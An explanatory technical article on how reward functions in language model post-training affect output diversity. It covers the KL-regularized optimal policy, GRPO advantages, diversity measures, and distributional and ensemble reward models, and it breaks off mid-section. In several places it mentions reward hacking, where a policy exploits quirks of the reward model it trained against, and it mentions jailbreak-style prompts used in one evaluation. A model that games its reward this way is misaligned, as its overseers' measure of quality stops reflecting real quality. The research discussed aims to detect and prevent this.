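# Reward designs that leave room for diverse, high-quality language model outputs

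## How a reward function shapes the variety of a model's answers

Large language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them to give answers that people want, in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward function gives each response a score, called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The answers usually improve, but they also tend to become more alike. A model that could once suggest a dozen places for a weekend away may keep suggesting the same two. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model's probability concentrates on one or a few responses even though others are as good.

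Losing variety matters little when a question has one right answer, but more when someone wants a joke, a story opening or a film to watch. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 1,100 open-ended prompts like these to 20 prominent models of the time and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 answers that differed in substance, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.04. Larger models often gave fewer than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers, a small group from one university, also wrote eight answers to each of 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models.

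Reward designs for diversity are meant to keep the improvement in quality without narrowing the variety of answers. They change the score or how training uses it, and all of them start from the same standard recipe.

### From human choices to a score

The recipe begins with preference data. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, both responses come from a model that has already trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each prompt and response a score r that accounts for the labelers' choices. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

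P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each get half of the choices. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response gets 73% of the choices, and if they differ by 0.1, it gets 52.5%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the predicted choices, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy either. A score of 5 on one prompt is therefore not comparable with a 5 on another, which complicates any design that relies on a fixed threshold.

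The Bradley-Terry formula also combines different people's preferences. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a dry joke and 40% prefer a silly one. The formula turns this split into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would give the same gap if every labeler chose the dry joke 60% of the time, so the gap doesn't show whether labelers disagreed with each other or shared the same weak preference.

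### The objective and its best policy

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Chasing reward alone would let the policy drift into text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. The objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before this stage:

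objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Let π(y) be the policy's probability of a response y, and p(y) the reference policy's. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y)/p(y)) over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and the strength β sets how heavily differences between them are penalized.

Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/p(y)). Rearranging gives

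objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ q), with q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, the constant that makes q add up to one. The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals q. So q is the optimal policy: reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalized.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since it runs over every possible text. It cancels, though, as soon as one compares two responses:

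log(q(A)/q(B)) = log(p(A)/p(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their account of lost diversity on this log-ratio identity.

Take two responses with equal reference probability and rewards 0.1 apart, and set β to 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. The optimal policy prefers the higher-scoring response by a factor of exp(100), or about 10^43. On the Bradley-Terry scale that same gap of 0.1 stood for a 52.5% preference, so a near-tie among labelers has become a certainty in the model. The general rule, for equal reference probabilities, is that the policy's odds are the labelers' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the 60/40 split over jokes stays 60/40. At β = 0.1 it is already 58 to 1. (Developers often rescale rewards, in which case the ratio of the gap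 to β is what counts.)

A made-up prompt with three possible responses, a request for a film to watch tonight, shows the whole distribution moving:

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comedy | 0.8 | 60% | 61% | 42% | 0.01% |
| A thriller | 0.9 | 30% | 34% | 58% | 99.99% |
| An off-topic reply | 0 | 10% | 5% | 0.002% | about 0% |

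At β = 1 the policy still goes off topic one time in twenty. At β = 0.1 it no longer gives the off-topic reply but still suggests both films, and at β = 0.01 it stops suggesting the comedy too. As β approaches 0, only the top-scoring response remains. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a policy as having no generation diversity.

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the KL term maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. The identity shows that this requires β to be large relative to the reward gaps among good responses. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a small simulation with two high-reward modes, where one was more likely under the reference policy and the other had a higher reward. The formula predicted a switch from one to the other at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies switched between 0.15 and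 0.10.

A different problem arises when two responses earn equal rewards. The reward term vanishes from the identity whatever the value of β, so the responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces one good joke 9% of the time, an equally good joke 1% of the time, and bad jokes otherwise. Training that removes the bad jokes raises the two good ones to 90% and 10%, so the first is still nine times as likely as the second. Mathematics has this structure by default, because every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1.

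GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on a toy problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Under ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. The identity explains why 1 was more common but not why any run settled on 2, so chance in the training process probably contributed to the narrowing too.

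Swapping the two distributions in the KL term gives forward KL, which has a reputation for covering more of the alternatives. Its optimal policy has a different formula, but responses with equal rewards also keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* limits the title's general claim to "common settings" such as a low β or equal verifiable rewards.

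### How GRPO gets there

The distribution q is where training would end if it worked perfectly. Real algorithms approach it by sampling. A common baseline in research on diversity is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO draws a group of responses to one prompt, scores them all, and computes for each an advantage:

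advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the policy update, notes that how useful the estimate is depends on the group's size and the spread of its rewards.

Suppose four story openings score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90. The mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation 0.043, so the best opening gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Training then makes those three less likely, even though they were nearly as good. Scores of 0.800, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.801 would give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases, since it gives extra weight to prompts whose scores vary little.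 The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss and isn't divided, so for the story openings the effect is roughly the same as making the penalty's coefficient, β, 23 times smaller. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) omit the division from their method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* because, they argue, it amplifies noise in fine-grained rewards.

If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) identifies very easy tasks, very hard tasks, and policies whose outputs have already become alike as typical cases. A policy that has lost its variety therefore gets little signal that could restore it. The advantages also don't depend on how similar the responses are, so four copies of a good joke are rewarded the same as four different jokes of equal quality.

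### What counts as variety

Most of the experiments concern how many different answers a model gives when it receives the same prompt several times, such as ten.

Variety across users is different from variety across repeated samples. If a model recommends horror films to people who like horror and musicals to people who like musicals, its answers vary across users even if each person gets the same answer every time. A model that recommends films at random does well on repeated sampling but doesn't match its recommendations to anyone's taste. Zhang and colleagues give the differing needs of users as one reason to want varied samples, but a count over samples cannot show whether the different answers reach the people who would want them.

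Kirk and Mediratta measure two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is the variety among several outputs for one input, and cross-input diversity is the variety among outputs for different inputs. A model that opens every reply with the same phrase lacks cross-input diversity. Kirk and Mediratta found that outputs were less diverse after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the recipe above) than after supervised fine-tuning.

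Variation in wording is easier to produce. Two stories with the same plot and different character names differ in many words, but a reader who has seen one gains little from the other. Several popular measures of diversity would still count the difference in wording.

### The measures

NoveltyBench's main measure, Distinct, is the number of semantically different answers among repeated samples, usually ten. Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. They apply this test with a classifier trained on human judgments. It agreed with people on 79% of test pairs, so small differences in Distinct deserve some caution. The benchmark also combines variety with quality in a measure called utility, a weighted average of the answers' quality scores. Scores run from 1 to 10, and repeats count as zero. Each position has 0.8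 times the weight of the one before, on the assumption that users gradually stop asking for more answers. Three different answers with qualities 8, 8 and 6 give a utility of 7.5, but if the second repeats the first, utility falls to 4.9. The two measures can rank models differently. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest Distinct of the 20 models, 6.74, but a utility of only 2.81, while Gemma-2-2B had a Distinct of 5.66 and a utility of 4.63.

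The distinct n-grams measure captures only variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the measure divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Using bigrams (two-word runs), the answers "try Rome" and "visit Rome" score 100% even though they give the same advice. "Go to Rome" and "go to Oslo" recommend different cities but score only 75%, because they share the bigram "go to", leaving three different bigrams out of four.

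Embedding distance reflects meaning more closely. A separate network turns each response into a vector, and the measure is the average distance between pairs of vectors. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 measures of this general type respond to the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly items fill them, and how far apart they are. Average pairwise distance is the most common choice in the literature, but several alternatives did better on all three. The test datasets held 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not carry over to ten answers to one prompt.

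One weakness of averages is easy to see. In a large sample made up evenly of two, four or eight completely unlike kinds of item, average dissimilarity is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, creeping toward 1. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed as a remedy, gives 2, 4 and 8. To compute it, one fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair of samples (1 for identical, 0 for wholly unlike), divides the table by n, takes its eigenvalues λ, and evaluates

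Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score measures the effective number of different items. Two answers with similarity 0.5 have eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. The score also depends on how evenly the samples are spread across different answers. If nine of ten samples are one joke and the tenth is an unrelated joke, Distinct is 2 and the Vendi score is 1.38. As with embedding distance, the result depends heavily on the choice of similarity function.

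Studies of mathematics and code mostly use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, three correct answers in ten give a pass@2 of 53%. Pass@k reflects diversity only indirectly. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k, while one that solves each problem half the time scores 50% on pass@1 but 99.9% on pass@10. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that more random sampling helps at large k. For one of their models, the best temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the sampling distribution, was 0.2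 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Pass@k does not measure variety among wrong answers or among right ones, so some mathematical studies also count different final answers. Using that count, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers below the base model's, even on questions that no sample had yet solved. Those questions had no rewarded answer to converge on, so the paper attributes the drop to concentration on solved questions spreading to unsolved ones.

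The choice of measure can decide the verdict. Here are three models before and after ordinary GRPO training on chat prompts:

| Model and study | Distinct | Wording measure | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues | 5.28 → 2.08 | 93.9% → 92.8% | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Li and colleagues | 2.95 → 2.31 | 91.7% → 94.6% | not reported |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GX-Chen and colleagues | 4.01 → 3.96 | 0.413 → 0.497 | 0.220 → 0.193 |

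Li and colleagues measure variety in wording by the share of distinct 4-grams, while GX-Chen and colleagues use a length-adjusted n-gram score. For the 8B Llama model, the number of different answers fell by more than half while the wording hardly changed. For the other two models, the wording became more varied while the range of meanings narrowed or stayed the same. The size of the loss also varies greatly. Qwen3-1.7B's drop in Distinct is well within the margin of error, so GRPO does not always cause a steep collapse.

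### What counts as quality

A model that produced random text would score very well on most of these diversity measures, so studies also report quality, which can mean three quite different things.

Quality often means a reward model's score. That score is more convincing when the reward model wasn't used in training, because a policy can learn to exploit the quirks of the one it trained against. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, GRPO raised the training score from 10.94 to 14.80. On test prompts, the score from an independent reward model with its own scale rose from 1.17 to 1.32, not much more than the uncertainty.

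In chat and creative writing, quality may instead be measured by win rate, which is how often a strong language model picks one model's answer over another's for the same prompt. AlpacaEval 2.0, a common test of this kind, corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The GRPO run that cut the 8B Llama model's Distinct to 2.08 raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 31.9% to 48.7%, trading diversity for quality. EQ-Bench converts such judgments of creative writing into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

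For mathematics and code, quality is accuracy, normally pass@1.

A few measures combine diversity and quality, such as utility in NoveltyBench. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* uses "effective semantic diversity", which is diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold.

### Where a design can act

The log-ratio identity has few moving parts, and the designs differ in which part they change.

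- The form of the score. A reward model can predict a range of scores for each response, and a gap of 0.1 between two wide ranges is then weak grounds for preferring either.
- Its dependence on the user. If r varies with the person asking, the 60/40 split over jokes becomes two rankings, one for each taste, and neither group has to lose.
- Its dependence on the other samples. Extra reward for being unlike the rest of the group, or one score for a whole set of answers, makes the fourth copy of a joke worth less than the first.
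- Its scale. A score that stops rising once a response is good enough removes the gaps among good responses, though the reference odds remain unless a further correction, such as GX-Chen and colleagues' MARA, cancels them.
- The target distribution. Training can aim for something other than q, for example probabilities proportional to the reward itself. Between the comedy at 0.8 and the thriller at 0.9, that would mean 47% and 53%.

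## Reward models that predict a range of scores instead of one

If 60% of people prefer one joke to another, a Bradley-Terry reward model reduces that split to a gap between the two jokes' scores. A distributional reward model instead predicts a spread of possible scores for each response. A joke that everyone finds fairly good can then have the same average score as one that half of people love and half dislike, but a much narrower spread.

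A score can be uncertain because people disagree about the response (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the reward model has seen too little similar data (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but it won't make people who like dry humor agree with people who don't. Only disagreement is a reason to keep several kinds of answer, while epistemic uncertainty is a reason for caution. *RewardUQ* (2026) expresses epistemic uncertainty as lower and upper confidence bounds on the score.

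### Why people disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual annotators' judgments in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

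The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting, unclear prompts and aesthetic taste were also frequent. For example, one prompt asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and choosing between two nonsense recipes is mostly a matter of taste. Errors such as made-up facts contributed to only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other when assigning causes, so these shares are rough, but most of the disagreement clearly did not come from annotator mistakes.

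Ordinary reward models handle such pairs badly. A model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on which was better. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was still 1.34, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied. By the log-ratio identity, a gap of 1.34 at β = 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response about 660,000 times as likely as the other if the reference policy assigns both the same probability.

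### How one score combines many people

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training combines judgments across hidden contexts according to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

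Suppose 60% of people rank a dry joke first, a pun second and a silly joke third, and the other 40% have the reverse ranking. The dry joke wins 60% of its comparisons, the pun 50% and the silly joke 40%. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these results place each joke about 0.27 above the next. At β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy tells the dry joke 93% of the time, the pun 6% and the silly joke 0.4%. It tells the pun, which nobody ranks first, 15 times as often as the silly joke, which 40% of people rank first.

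The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to 80% of users and mentioning it is worth 10 points to the other 20%, mentioning it has the higher average value, 2 points against 0.8. But leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons, so it gets the higher Borda score.

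The two rankings agree in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. But no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. A better reward model therefore can't fully solve the problem without information beyond comparisons.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a version that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. It treats the score as a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so the chance that someone prefers A to B is the chance that A's draw is higher:

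P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.3, 88% of people prefer A. With standard deviations of 1.5, the same difference in means gives only 59%.

To test whether DPL detects hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained it on a dataset in which half of the comparisons favored the more helpful response and half favored the more harmless one, without labeling which was which. Differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in predicted scores, with the rest attributed to hidden context. When DPL was trained on the helpfulness half alone, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation, and on the harmlessness half alone, 77%.

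Later Gaussian models changed the training data or the formula. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains its model, URM, on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains its model, PURM, on comparisons of two responses. PURM keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but averages the resulting probability over the possible scores of both responses.

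Sun and colleagues measure a response's uncertainty by how much its score distribution overlaps with those of other responses. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, this uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as it should if it tracks disagreement in the labels. But it was also higher on unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text. URM's variance also rose on arithmetic problems, which Lou and colleagues used as a stand-in for unfamiliar data. A wide range from either model can therefore reflect disagreement in the labels, unfamiliar material or both.

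Reward models that predict a range of scores identify contested pairs better than Bradley-Terry models do, but they still miss many. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a strongly contested pair as more contested than a pair on which annotators agree, where guessing gives 50%. Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%. A Gaussian model with DPL's loss reached 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but it was much worse at predicting which response people preferred. The researchers' own Gaussian model, which distinguishes slight from strong preferences and allows for correlation between the two scores, reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It also predicted preferences as well as Bradley-Terry did. A classifier that predicts the distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2.

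### Why comparisons can't fix the scale

The Gaussian formula gives the same predicted preferences if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by ten, or if the same constant is added to every mean. Comparisons alone therefore cannot identify the means and variances, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to this arbitrary scale. Multiplying the means by ten while β stays fixed has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten. It also makes a penalty on variance ten times larger relative to the means, because the variances grow a hundredfold.

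The remedy that Fang and colleagues published in May 2026 adds two fixed bars, or anchors: a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Extra labels record whether a response clears each one. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of clearing them, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

If the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1, a joke that clears them 69% and 31% of the time has z-values of 0.5 and −0.5, so its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1. A joke that clears them 98% and 2% of the time has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only about 0.25. Comparing the two jokes directly would produce an even split, which would not reveal this difference.

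In the experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on RewardBench was 79.4% for Bradley-Terry, 78.7% for the plain Gaussian model and 83.8% for the best anchored version. The anchored models had information from a strong outside judge that the others lacked, so the gain may not come only from fixing the scale. The proof treats each label as a random draw from the response's range of scores, but an existing reward model gives the same response the same score every time, which makes it less certain that the learned variance measures human disagreement.

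### When opinions form two camps

A Gaussian has a single peak. If half the raters give a joke 0 and half give it 4, the closest Gaussian is centered on 2, a score that nobody gave. Such splits are common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 24% of responses in HelpSteer2's repeated ratings received both low and high helpfulness scores.

A reward model can allow more peaks by predicting a probability for each possible score. One version of DPL does this, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to a fixed set of ordered ratings. The Quantile Reward Model (QRM), from *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024), instead predicts quantiles, the values below which 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of scores fall. For the 90% quantile, for example, the training loss is nine times as large when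 the prediction is too low as when it is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up until 90% of scores lie below it.

QRM predicts quantiles of the score for each of 19 attributes and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The formula averages the quantiles, although Dorka describes the result as a mixture. Averaging can merge separate peaks into one. If all helpfulness scores are near 0.9 and all safety scores near 0.1, a mixture with equal weights has two peaks, but averaging the quantiles gives one peak near 0.5.

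*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) adds a small network to an existing reward model. The network estimates how well a response and a possible score fit together, which defines a distribution over scores that can take any shape. Its training targets, however, are the existing model's scores with noise added. Lochab and Zhang also drop the pairs on which those scores contradict the human choice, about a quarter of the data. Some of these may be pairs that people disagree about, which a model of disagreement would need. When scoring a response, the method searches for the most likely score and returns only that.

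The most flexible design is the Diffusion Reward Model, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. It starts with random noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by a representation of the prompt and response, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 samples from the predicted distribution, which can have any number of peaks.

They also compared the predictions with repeated human ratings. For helpfulness, rated from 0 to 4, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80, compared with 1.03 when every response received the same dataset-wide distribution. For correctness, the diffusion model did better on this distance but worse on two other measures. Predictions with several separate peaks became more common as people disagreed more, but the model also often made them where people largely agreed. They made up 63% of predictions for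 responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, and 38% where the ratings differed by at most one point.

### What happens when the range becomes one number

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward for each response, and the simplest choice is the mean of the predicted distribution, μ(y). The mean replaces r(y) in the objective, so the optimal policy is still proportional to the reference probability, now multiplied by exp(μ(y)/β). A gap of 0.1 between two responses' means therefore changes their relative odds by the same factor as a gap of 0.1 between scalar scores, however wide the predicted ranges are.

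Using a random draw from the distribution as the reward each time doesn't change this optimum, because the objective averages over the draws. When Sun and colleagues tried this with PURM, it produced a worse policy than their uncertainty penalty did. GRPO is a partial exception because it divides by the spread of scores in the group. For the four story openings scoring 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90, adding random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 would cut the best opening's average advantage from 1.73 to about 0.16. That would weaken the push toward outputs that score only slightly higher, but Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this effect because they trained with PPO.

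Other ways of summarizing the distribution lead to the same form. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an optimistic and a pessimistic summary:

effective reward = ±β log(average of exp(±r/β))

The plus signs give extra weight to high possible scores and the minus signs to low ones. For a Gaussian, the result is exactly μ + σ²/(2β) or μ − σ²/(2β). The optimal policy keeps the same form, with the effective reward in place of the mean. Here is the effect on a divisive joke with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3, and a mild joke with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1, at β = 0.1:

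| Summary | Divisive joke | Mild joke | Optimal odds, equal reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.7 to 1 for the divisive joke |
| Optimistic | 1.25 | 0.75 | 148 to 1 for the divisive joke |
| Pessimistic | 0.35 | 0.65 | 20 to 1 for the mild joke |

The pessimistic summary puts the other joke ahead, while the optimistic one widens the divisive joke's lead. Both concentrate the policy on one joke more than the mean does. Subtracting 1.25 times the variance would make these two jokes equal, but the same coefficient wouldn't balance other pairs. Hahami and colleagues designed the pessimistic summary to stop policies from exploiting errors in the reward model (reward hacking), not to preserve variety. When the spread comes from disagreement, the pessimistic summary penalizes any answer that some people love and others dislike.

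Using only the mean can make collapse worse than with Bradley-Terry. A 60/40 preference fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 (the square root in the Gaussian formula), and also fits a difference of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. If the spread is discarded, the optimal odds at β = 0.1 are 12 to 1 in the first case and about 70 billion to 1 in the second. Bradley-Terry has no variance to adjust, so it can represent a close vote only by a small gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents a wider separation between chosen and rejected responses as an advantage of its training objective, but wider gaps would concentrate the policy further unless β rises with them.

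### What the training experiments measured

The experiments with these models mostly tested whether the policy produced better answers or avoided reward hacking. In the table, a gold score is a rating from a larger reward model that stands in for human judgment.

| Reward model | Score used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| QRM, Dorka | Mean, or a utility that stresses low scores | The utility raised the low end of the predicted scores, with a similar mean reward |
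| URM, Lou and colleagues | Score with a penalty for high uncertainty | Win rate over the starting model was 60.2% without the penalty and higher with it |
| PURM, Sun and colleagues | Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | Best win rate against GPT-4o was 54.7%, versus 49.1% with Bradley-Terry |
| Energy-based, Lochab and Zhang | Most likely score | Higher peak gold scores and later reward hacking |
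| Two-anchor, Fang and colleagues | One score per response | Gold scores stayed high, while the plain Gaussian model's fell quickly |
| Diffusion, Wang and colleagues | Mean of the samples | MT-Bench chat score of 74.8, versus 73.6 with the better of two scalar models |

None of these experiments reported how diverse the trained policy's outputs were, whether measured by Distinct, variety in wording or embedding distance. They give some evidence that distributional reward models can improve quality, but no evidence that the policies kept more kinds of answers.

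DPL's main experiment tested only the reward model, without training a policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get around safety training. The standard model did so 25% of the time. The DPL model that predicts a probability for each score did so 13% of the time when it ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores. This ranking rule is useful for safety, where one group's strong objection may be a good reason to reject an answer. For jokes and stories, it would favor whatever the fewest people dislike. Dorka's utility has a similar effect by design, since it gives a response whose predicted scores have one low and one high peak less credit than a response with a single peak at the same average.

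### Turning the spread into variety

A predicted range can still help if training does more than reduce it to one number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest detecting contested examples and removing them from reinforcement learning or handling them separately. A simple version would give two responses equal rewards when their ranges overlap heavily, so that a small difference in means wouldn't favor one of them. The two responses would then keep the odds they had under the reference model, so a joke that started out rare would stay rare. The researchers tested their detector by using it to find divisive prompts in an evaluation benchmark, but they didn't train a policy with it.

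Another option is to reward several responses together, as ROSA and other set-level designs do. Suppose half of users score a dry joke as 1 and the rest score it as 0, and the same is true of a silly joke. If the two jokes appeal to opposite halves, offering both raises the average of users' best scores to 1. If they appeal to the same half, the average stays at 0.5. The predicted distribution for each joke is the same in both cases, so a reward model can only tell them apart if it also predicts how opinions of the two jokes are correlated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues include such a correlation during training, estimated from how many annotators called the pair a tie, but their evaluations use only each response's mean and variance.

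## Reward ensembles that penalize or reward uncertainty

A reward ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons. When the models score a response differently, the training data doesn't determine what its score should be. The ensemble uses these differences to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. A Gaussian reward head can't easily separate this uncertainty from differences of opinion among people. Training can subtract the uncertainty from the reward to steer the policy away from responses that the reward models may have misjudged, or add it to encourage the policy to try them.

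### Estimating what the reward model doesn't know

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data can rank new responses quite differently. Training a policy against one of the models increases their disagreement.

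The spread of the scores measures disagreement between reward models only if the models share a zero point. Bradley-Terry training does not set that point, so one model might score two jokes 1 and 2 while another scores them 11 and 12, even though they agree perfectly on how the jokes compare. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

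Models that start from the same pretrained network also tend to share mistakes. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built such ensembles to judge summaries and found that the ensembles' uncertainty correlated only weakly with their errors, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore pretrained five networks from scratch. They had a model write many summaries of each text and kept the one with the highest average score. With the separately pretrained ensemble, the chosen summaries beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one pretrained network and 85.3% for a single reward model.

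Pretraining five networks takes a lot of computation, so in many later designs the ensemble members share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each member its own final layer on a shared network and uses the lowest score. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save computation, including small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters and averaging the members' weights into one model. Averaging the weights removes the disagreement between members that an uncertainty penalty or bonus is based on.

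*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty: several small output networks, several LoRA adapters, randomly switching off parts of one network (dropout), and a Bayesian linear layer. The Bayesian version needs only one model. If z is the network's vector for a response and H summarizes the vectors in the training comparisons, then

spread = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The spread is small when the training data covered z's direction well and large when it did not. All four methods turn the spread into confidence bounds by adding and subtracting a multiple of it. A good method produces bounds that don't overlap when the model ranks two responses correctly and do overlap when it ranks them wrongly. No method was always best. The size of the underlying network and whether it had already been tuned as a reward model mattered most. The comparison excluded reinforcement learning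 by design, so it provides no evidence about how varied a policy's answers are.

### Pessimism, optimism and the optimal policy

Pessimism uses the lower bound as the reward, and optimism uses the upper bound:

pessimistic reward = mean − k × spread

optimistic reward = mean + k × spread

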